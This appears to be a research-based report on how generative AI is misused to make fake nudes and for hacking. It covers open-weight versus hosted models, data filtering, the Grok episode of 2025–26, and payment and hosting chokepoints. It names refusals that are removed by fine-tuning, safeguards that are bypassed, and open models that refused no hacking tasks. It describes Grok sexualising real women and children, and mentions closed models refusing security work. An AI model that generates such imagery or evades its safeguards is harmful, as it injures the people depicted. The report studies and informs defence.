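An image generator that refuses to make fake nudes can usually make them, because its developer trained it on pictures that included naked people and then trained it to refuse certain requests. If the training data includes too few such pictures, the generator can't make convincing fake nudes even with every safeguard switched off.

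Peter would hardly notice the difference on a hosted model, because he gets no picture either way. But people with access to a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as often easy. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have fine-tuned specifically to have no safeguards.

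Adding a missing ability takes more work, because somebody has to gather suitable examples and train the model on them, but it is rarely impossible. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the job laborious.

### What the best free model allows

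Abusers can do at least as much as the best freely available model can do, provided they can run it or pay someone who does. Refusals by hosted models can therefore hold back only abilities beyond that minimum. A new open-weight model raises the minimum if it is better than the models people already have. Releasing a worse model, or a very well-behaved one, leaves the minimum unchanged.

Developers have little left to withhold for still images, because generators good enough to make images that could humiliate a classmate have been free since 2022. The same is true for most criminal uses of text, such as phishing emails.

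The minimum access that abusers have to voice cloning depends as much on ordinary companies as on open-weight models, because most of the companies Consumer Reports tested accepted a ticked box as proof of consent. Open-weight voice models would matter more if all of those companies introduced strict checks.

After a year, an image generator can still make the same fake nudes, but a hacking model's targets are better protected because defenders can repair the flaws that models find, especially if they get to use the best closed models first.

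### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

The baseline capability available for generating images rose sharply in 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from that year, one hosted and one open-weight.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and ran it only on its own computers. The company said it had removed sexual images from the training data. It also blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make synthetic intimate imagery of particular people.

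Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and let anyone download the weights. The model came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, but people running their own copy could ignore the terms and switch off the filter. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web that included a lot of pornography and some child sexual abuse material.

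Other people soon made Stable Diffusion far more useful for abuse. DreamBooth, a technique published in September, could train an image model to reproduce a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs. Hobbyists fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on pornography and built simple interfaces for people who couldn't program. Stable Diffusion and models derived from it became the main tools for making synthetic intimate imagery.

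The models differed in both openness and training data, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. DALL-E 2 had only four months without an open rival. From August onwards, anyone who wanted a fake nude had an easier option, so DALL-E 2's clean record may also partly reflect abusers going elsewhere.

Stability AI's later models are a better test of the effect of training data, because the company released all of them with open weights. It filtered adult images out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but apparently included them again for SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each model generation and for fine-tuned versions tagged as sexual.

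| Model | Search hits for sexual images | Sexual versions | Sexual versions per 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The raw numbers in the first column greatly overstate the filter's effect. Stable Diffusion 1.x had about 200 times as many sexual versions as 2.x, but the ratios in the last column imply that it also had about 80 times as many ordinary ones. Hardly anyone was building on 2.x for any purpose. Relative to ordinary versions, sexual ones were about 60% less common for 2.x than for 1.x, which is still a large effect.

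The filter probably contributed to the model's unpopularity. Users complained on Reddit that it was bad at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles, and one wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not generate sexual content. A developer that filters its data may lose customers to one that doesn't, which may be why Stability AI changed course.

Filtering nudity out of Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data probably didn't prevent many fake nudes. It made the new model nearly useless for abuse, but people who disliked that model could keep using the first version, which was already on their computers. Filtering the first version would have achieved much more, because abusers would have had to train it on nudity themselves or wait for another company to release an unfiltered model.

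### Ten families of video models

Developers faced this choice again with video generators. Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. As of October 2025, these models belonged to ten families, each made up of all the versions and derivatives of one developer's model.

The researchers then tried to find out which model families people used for sexual content. They explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most had no way to count results. They settled on six Reddit forums (three for sexual content and three for other AI art), Civitai, and an archive that keeps Civitai models available after moderators remove them. For each family, they counted search results and calculated its share of the sexual material and its share of the ordinary material.

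| Model family | Sexual results on Reddit (ordinary in brackets) | Sexual models on Civitai and the archive | Sexual videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | Not counted |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video | Under 1% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |
| Other six | 8% (41%) | 9% (24%) | Under 1% (under 1%) |

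Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use the first four families disproportionately for sexual content. The evidence is good for Wan 2.x, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which had a larger share of the sexual material than of the ordinary material on all three measures. It is weak for HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, which each had a larger share of the sexual material on only one measure. Even for Wan, the share on Civitai was only slightly higher for sexual videos (94%) than for ordinary ones (91%).

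Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering sexual material from Wan's training data, and the company didn't answer the researchers' questions. None of the ten developers reported testing whether fine-tuning could make their model produce sexual content. But safeguards can't explain the whole pattern, because Mochi 1's developer reported none either, and the model had under 1% of the sexual results on Reddit and 4% of the ordinary ones. Makers of sexual videos probably choose models for much the same reasons as everyone else, such as picture quality and a good supply of add-ons.

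All these figures cover sexual content in general. Kamachee and colleagues use it as a proxy for synthetic intimate imagery because searching for that imagery directly would be legally and ethically risky, and people who make it tend to hide it. They acknowledge that some sexual AI videos are cartoons, though they saw no sign that these ten families were used mainly for cartoons.

A bigger problem is that realistic sexual videos can show people who don't exist or who have agreed to appear, so the proxy can't measure how much abuse there is. It is a better guide to which tools abusers use, since a model needs nearly the same abilities whether or not the video is abusive. The earlier study of nudification on 4chan, which looked at abuse directly, also found that Wan and Stable Diffusion were the main model families.

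Hawkins' count of nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models is a closer measure of the harm, because each model reproduces a real person's likeness. It doesn't measure the number of victims, since one celebrity can have many models and people can use a model for a harmless portrait, or the number of images people made. But it does show the limits of filtering training data. A small add-on can teach a model a face that was never in that data, so a developer could remove every photograph of an actress and still not protect her.

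A later search by Kamachee and colleagues is less informative. In May 2026 they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with names containing words often associated with synthetic intimate imagery, and found more than 29,000. The words included "realistic" and "girl", so the total must include many models that have nothing to do with abuse.

### How far behind open models are

The gap in general ability between open and closed models has shrunk to a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

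The gap seems somewhat wider in hacking. In July, AISI found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The tests were different, so that estimate doesn't necessarily mean the gap is growing again. But closed models had improved unusually fast in April, and AISI had warned that open ones might not catch up at the same pace.

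A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human would need. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

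The British and American testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in a simulated attack on a company network. According to TechInformed, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The institutes still considered Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone had given it instructions and initial access, so a gang that targets such companies may not need a closed model.

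Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The two open models didn't get as far as the best closed ones, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

Open models are much further behind on refusals than on capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

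Government testers found similar but less stark results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software for attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did, which implies it blocked some. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks either.

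The absence of refusals in GLM-5.2 saves a skilled attacker only some work, since he could have removed them anyway. It matters more for people who use the model unmodified. Few of them own a computer that can run it, so they often use it through a company that hosts it. Closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to get around those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. But the developers of those models can fix the weaknesses for every user, while Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, can do so only on its own service.

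### Filtering the training data

Since refusals are easy to remove, developers have looked for protections that last longer. O'Brien and colleagues tested one in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed material related to biological threats from a language model's training data, then measured how well the model resisted attempts to teach it the subject. Casper, who worked on the study, says the model resisted about ten times better than models that developers had tried to protect after training. Those protections usually failed after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best.

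The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering doesn't stop users from supplying the missing information themselves, for example by giving the model a textbook.

Filtering training data doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suggest that it works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and that it does little against simple tendencies such as toxic language.

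The ability to generate nudity is difficult to withhold. A developer can fairly easily find and remove naked pictures from the training data, but anyone who wants to restore the ability can find plenty of pornography online to train on. Filtering therefore creates extra work mainly for the people who modify and sell models, who do it once for everyone else.

Hacking skills are harder still to withhold, because programming and defence require much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 showed this. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with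 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but it kept more than four fifths of its improvement over Kimi K3. One reason may be that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that Moonshot made the cuts only in these later stages. The model therefore still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in its original training. The extra programming training presumably helped too, since getting better at finding bugs also means getting better at exploiting them.

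Moonshot did achieve its narrower goal. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, already solved 85.7% of the tasks. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten that by almost five percentage points, while the filtered one did not beat it. The cuts therefore kept at most five points of ability from attackers, even though they lowered Kimi's score by 9.5 points. Deeper cuts would have achieved nothing more on this measure as long as DeepSeek's model was available.

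### Making safeguards last and delaying release

A developer can also try to remove an ability after training, a process called unlearning. With most methods, a small amount of fine-tuning can bring the ability back. There has been some progress with image models. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images while still allowing the model to learn harmless ones. Even so, 2,500 steps may not deter someone who plans to sell the result.

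A developer can also release a model gradually, first offering it as a hosted service, watching how people misuse it, and fixing what it can before publishing the weights. Another option is to publish part of the model and keep the rest on the developer's own computers, though researchers haven't yet made this secure and efficient enough to be attractive.

In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners tested the model during that time, and that Z.ai then released the weights. Two weeks is enough time to find an obvious problem or warn the makers of some vulnerable software, but far too little for hospitals and small businesses to install the fixes.

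A company could also withhold the weights entirely, which would keep the ability above the floor until a competitor released an equally good model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It calls for developers to agree on common standards and to open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Such an agreement would have to include the few companies that make the best open models, because their models set the floor.

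### The case for releasing weights

Open-weight models have large benefits unrelated to abuse. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Users can adapt a model to their work, and they can rely on it for years because the developer can't change or withdraw their copy. AISI warns about open models' hacking ability but also uses them for some of its safety research.

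Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no real commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who can diagnose diseased cassava plants using a phone with no signal. A company selling access to a hosted model would have little reason to serve either. Casper adds that open weights keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and considers this benefit hard to overstate, even though much of his research is about the dangers.

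Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. He is probably right about hospitals, but restricting open models would also leave defenders dependent on closed ones, which sometimes refuse to help with security work.

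Some of the warnings come from interested parties. Just after GLM-5.3 appeared, Greg Brockman spoke out against releasing open models with advanced hacking skills. He is the president of OpenAI, which mainly sells access to closed models. He may still be right, since AISI has similar concerns and no such interest. But his commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence about a specific ability before restricting a whole model.

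Opponents of restrictions can also repeat the substitution argument, since the old models will remain available. Kamachee and colleagues reply with evidence from online piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find it. This evidence supports making abusive models harder to find more than filtering new ones. Filtering is most useful when a new model would be clearly better than anything already available, as with video generators in 2025.

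The benefits of openness also differ between kinds of model. Neither the Māori broadcaster nor the cassava farmers need a video generator that can make pornography. Filtering such a model's training data would limit what artists and consenting adults could make with it, and the developer might lose users, as Stability AI did. These losses seem modest compared with the abuse of people who never agreed to appear. Removing hacking knowledge from a language model would be a greater loss, because the people who repair software need it too.

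## What happened when Grok complied and was then restricted

For about two weeks in the winter of 2025–26, Grok complied with nudification requests that its mainstream competitors try to refuse, and then its developer restricted it. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on refusals, meaning an unplanned event that changes the one condition researchers want to test. If refused users easily go elsewhere, a model that starts complying should mostly take customers from nudification sites, and total abuse should hardly change.

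### From launch to restriction

Grok has a public account on Musk's social network, X. Anyone can tag it under somebody else's post, and it replies in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Users were soon asking Grok to undress women and children. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a CNN report that this followed a meeting at which Musk complained about restrictions on Grok's image tools.

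On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting that day, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users on 9 January 2026 (8 January according to the New York Times). The number of images fell significantly, but subscribers could still undress people in images, and Futurism noted that this was still free on Grok's website. On 14 January X added technical restrictions and said nobody could use the account to put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and her colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in some other revealing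 clothes. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website.

The first of these measures set a price instead of refusing requests. The second could have been a filter, a retrained model or both. Neither worked completely. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures were still on Grok's platform.

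### Investigations without a verdict

Governments reacted within days. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed the new restrictions but kept the case open.

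Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in the autumn. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that Ofcom had found a separate fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. X fixed it, and Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had made no finding on those duties and planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because the law does not cover images made that way.

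The European Union opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission said it would examine whether X had done this before adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

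X restricted Grok long before any regulator had ruled against it, but probably after threats had begun to worry the company. Threats also make it harder to isolate the effect of Grok's refusals. Musk had warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, so some users may have stopped because they feared the law rather than because Grok refused.

### Three million images

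The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, which took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of the 4.6 million is about three million images, or 190 a minute according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

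A random sample of this size is accurate to within one percentage point for the overall share. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, but if the centre classified them correctly, the true number is probably between 19,000 and 28,000.

The centre's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. It counted any image that showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of a woman already wearing a bikini would presumably count even if the user had only asked Grok to change the background. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the centre did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some clearly had consented, since Indicator noticed many adult performers asking Grok to undress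 them in their own photographs to get attention.

Two other counts support the general picture. Conger and her colleagues used AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They counted only women and gave what they call a conservative estimate of 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images. Bouchaud examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

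Three million is therefore too high as a count of abusive images on X, but the true number must still be very large. If only one in ten of the three million was abusive, Grok made 300,000 abusive images in 11 days. By comparison, MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos at the height of its popularity in 2023, though these were far more explicit than a typical Grok picture and took much longer to make.

### Requests after the restrictions

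The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted requests instead of images. Its search found over 428,000 posts from November 2025 to 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, so almost nine in ten came before February.

This search is a better guide to the trend than to the total. Over five months, it found only a seventh as many requests as the number of sexualised images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated Grok had produced in 11 days. The search must have missed many requests, or the centre must have counted many images that nobody had asked Grok to sexualise. The institute also included some requests that were humiliating but not sexual, such as one to put a woman in a niqab.

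The peak was over by 11 January, three days before the technical restrictions, so those restrictions can't have started the decline. The charge introduced on 9 January may have started it, but users may also have been getting bored. Indicator predicted at the time that the requests would fade along with the trend. Requests then more than halved between February and March, perhaps because the trend was passing or because people were learning that Grok no longer complied.

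Researchers at Delft University of Technology found that Grok had not stopped producing such images. The institute had thought that Grok appeared to have stopped, but the researchers looked much more closely.

### The Delft study

For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected 2,039,067 public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. X had declined to give them data, so they used ten research accounts to save the newest conversations at random times of day. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the team could still examine pictures from 50,041 of these.

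An AI model searched for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for synthetic intimate imagery of a real person and Grok provided it. The model was good at finding such cases but raised many false alarms, so one of the researchers checked all 2,643 conversations it flagged and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all conversations searched. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and so may have consented; excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%.

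Of the people in these images, 80.9% looked feminine, and 85.9% of the conversations targeted one person. An AI model classified 25.1% of the targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, but these figures are shaky because the model was right only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it. Musk was among the most frequent targets.

Swimwear, which X had specifically promised to block, featured in only 5.2% of the confirmed cases. Other sexualised outfits featured in 54.1%, and 42.2% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. X may have blocked the best-known request fairly well while failing to block many others. Users may also have asked for swimwear less often.

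A small group of users made most of these images. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. The restrictions may have driven away casual users and left the determined ones. But Fontana and her colleagues have no data from before January, so the use of Grok may always have been this concentrated.

| Count | Period | What it measured | Result |
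|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Images of people in revealing clothing or sexual positions, with or without consent | 65% of Grok's images |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | November to 1 April | Posts asking Grok to change a woman's appearance, whether or not it did | Over 428,000 |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for synthetic intimate imagery and got it | About 3% of conversations with a Grok image |

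There is no single before-and-after figure for the abuse. Comparing 65% with 3% does not show that the restrictions removed 95% of it, because the 65% includes bikini pictures that nobody asked Grok to sexualise, while the 3% covers only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. The 3% also does not show how often Grok refused, because the researchers analysed only conversations in which it made an image. The share would be the same whether Grok had fulfilled all of 1,526 requests or one in a hundred of 152,600.

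### Why people used Grok when they could have used a website

The surge suggests that refused users do not easily find a substitute. Before Grok complied, anyone could buy a fake nude for about 31 cents. At that price, the highest estimate of nudification sites' revenue, $36 million a year, amounts to about 3.5 million images every 11 days. If Grok's three million images had replaced paid ones, the sites would have lost most of their business in early January. This is very unlikely, since the ten busiest received 161 million visits between December and February. Many of the Grok images probably came from people who would never have visited a nudification site.

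Publicity is one rival explanation. Grok made 4.6 million images in the 11 days from 29 December and 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, which leaves about 200,000 for the feature's first two days, or 100,000 a day. That is roughly six times the daily number in the week before the feature appeared. After Musk's bikini picture, the number rose to almost 500,000 a day. Both totals are rounded and may come from different data, but the feature seems to have increased use a great deal, and publicity seems to have then increased it much more.

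To the extent that publicity caused the surge, the surge overstates lasting demand, and some of the decline would have happened without the restrictions. But if the model had refused, the publicity would have led to many requests but very few pictures.

A second explanation is that many users wanted to humiliate a woman in public, which a nudification site does not let them do. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that people typically posted their requests under women's own photographs, often in threads that became increasingly vulgar. Some asked Grok to put Jeffrey Epstein in the background. One prompt reported in the press described a woman as a corpse in a morgue. The institute concluded that the users wanted the woman to know about the abuse and others to see it. One woman replied to a picture of herself on 5 January, telling Grok that she had not given permission and that it should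 delete the picture immediately.

Grok also distributed its images instantly. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that abusers previously had to take: find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the image in private, and publish it somewhere. This gave an abuser several chances to give up or reconsider, including after he had seen the image but before anyone else had. On X, the photograph was usually there already, the tool was in the same thread, and he only had to write one sentence for Grok to post the image publicly.

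The last two explanations don't support the claim that refusals are futile. If a website is a poor substitute for Grok because it offers no audience, then a refusal by Grok prevents harm that the website would not have caused. But both explanations limit what the episode can show about other models. Peter asks a chatbot in private for a picture of his colleague that he wants for himself, so the crowd on X is weak evidence of how many men like him would give up after a refusal.

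The easiest substitute after 14 January was probably Grok's own app and website, which still made sexual images in private. Some users may have moved there, where researchers could not count them. Some abusers already preferred privacy. Indicator quotes one who complained that people using Grok under women's posts would ruin it for everybody and should stick to private groups. A picture made in private is still abuse, but it does not automatically appear in front of the victim and her followers.

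Other users may have moved to nudification sites, which were easy to find from X. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 5,745 direct links to commercial nudification services in the X posts it collected between December and March. More than 3,600 accounts also promoted one tool over 7,000 times between November and April. People who found through Grok that they enjoyed making such pictures may have been more willing to follow those links than they would have been in November. If so, restricting Grok in January prevented less harm than refusing from the start would have.

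Weekly traffic to the sites would help show how many people moved to them, but the institute's figures average visitors over December to March, combining the weeks before, during and after the surge. Even a clear rise in late January would be hard to interpret, because some people surely learned from news coverage that nudification sites existed. The institute counted 3,307 news posts about synthetic intimate imagery in December and 18,510 in January.

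## Chokepoints: payments, hosting, model libraries, app stores and search

xAI could restrict Grok, but it had no control over the nudification sites that some of Grok's users may have turned to. Those sites have no reason to refuse customers, but any of the ordinary companies that supply them with web addresses, hosting, payments or visitors could stop.

How much a company's withdrawal would hurt sellers depends on whether the company is a chokepoint, meaning a supplier that many sellers depend on and cannot quickly or cheaply replace. The number of sellers it serves can be a misleading measure on its own, because the time they need to replace it also matters. Suppose a hosting company drops 104 of 181 sites, and each takes a day to find a new host. The sites lose 104 days of business in total. Now suppose a payment firm drops the 36 sites it serves, and each needs 30 days to replace it.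 Those sites lose 1,080 days, about ten times as many, although the payment firm served only about a third as many sites as the hosting company.

### Lessons from the spam trade

The idea of going after payments comes from research on spam. In 2011 a group of computer scientists followed links in junk email to shops selling counterfeit drugs, watches and software, and bought some of the goods. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but sellers could easily have got around any action against it, because a new address cost under a dollar and there were about 900 registrars to choose from.

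The banks were a much better target. Three of them handled the payments for over 95% of the goods. A seller who lost a merchant account, which lets a business accept cards, needed days or weeks to arrange another.

In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, some of whom had taken part in the earlier research, tested whether closing these accounts worked. By late 2011, brand owners had begun trying to get them closed. They bought counterfeits from suspicious shops and sent the evidence to Visa or Mastercard. The card network then traced the payment to the seller's bank and told the bank to deal with the account or face fines.

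All but a few accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then placed more orders to see how the sellers coped.

| After an account stopped working | 48 accounts with a complaint | 185 accounts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Next order went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Next order went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

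The complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but they hardly changed the share of cases in which sales stopped altogether, since 18% of accounts that vanished for other reasons also had no working successor.

However, results differed between the two main trades, with sales stopping after six of the 16 complaints about counterfeit software but only four of the 32 about drugs. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support them. In November 2011, one software operation told its promoters that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A forum member soon wrote that all such operations had closed, although McCoy and colleagues note two exceptions.

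They think the software campaign succeeded because one manufacturer pursued every seller and every new account. Even a bank that specialises in risky customers has little interest in a customer whose account will be gone within a month. The complaints about drug sales were less thorough, and the drug trade was larger and more profitable.

Even sellers who found another bank often lost money. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a seller who had to leave could lose all of it, in many cases more than $1 million. Sellers adapted by keeping accounts at several banks, and one had up to four at once. Fourteen drug operations called customers before charging them, which made test purchases harder but presumably also put off some real buyers.

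### How nudification sites take payment

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned 181 nudification sites and found references to Square on 39, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. These references don't prove that the sites have merchant accounts with these companies, because anyone can copy a Visa logo onto a web page, and a seller might do so to reassure customers.

The institute's researchers followed the payment process on 28 of the busier sites and found card payments going through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Peter would see what looks like a normal card checkout, but an intermediary would take his money and the seller would receive cryptocurrency. The seller may therefore never need a bank that knows what he sells.

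This makes the method from the spam trade harder to repeat, because a test purchase leads to the intermediary's bank instead of the seller's. The method could still be useful if a few intermediaries serve most of the sites, since they would be better targets than any single seller's account and they also need banks and card networks. The number of intermediaries is unclear.

Some sellers accept cryptocurrency directly. The scan found references to it on 24 sites, which is probably an undercount because some payment systems create a new address for every purchase. Card companies can't block these payments, but they are less convenient for customers who have never owned cryptocurrency. In the spam era, one large online pharmacy got over 95% of its revenue through card networks. If nudification customers are at all similar, the sites would lose many impulsive buyers without the card option.

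One site with over a million visits a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies and recruits people to collect customers' money through personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Cash App, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The site probably finds ordinary card processing hard to get or keep, since a seller with a dependable merchant account would have little need for these arrangements.

Users can also pay with Telegram Stars, the app's own currency, which they buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend inside Telegram. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, and many nudification bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Telegram is a chokepoint for those bots because it runs both the app and the currency, so it could cut off a bot's income without involving a bank. Apple and Google handle the purchase of Stars but probably can't tell what a customer will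 spend them on.

In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general asked six payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to actively look for sellers of deepfake sexual imagery and cut them off. In their letter, quoted by Ding and colleagues, they complained that sellers display the companies' logos. The institute's findings suggest that a logo is weak evidence that a company handles a seller's payments, and that the companies would have to trace actual payments. The institute also found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies know nudification sites use their services. Telling them is therefore a sensible first step, and they could not claim ignorance afterwards.

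### Hosting and web addresses

Cloudflare serves 104 of the 181 sites, or about 58%. It delivers their pages quickly and protects them from attacks meant to overload them. Another 28 sites use Vercel, so the two companies together serve almost three quarters of the sites. An earlier Indicator audit of 85 nudification sites, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of them.

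The Institute for Strategic Dialogue argues that action by a few such companies could disrupt much of the trade. It also warns that the sites run on modern software that lets their operators move quickly to another provider. The second point matters more, because sellers can replace Cloudflare, which makes it a weak chokepoint even though many of them depend on it.

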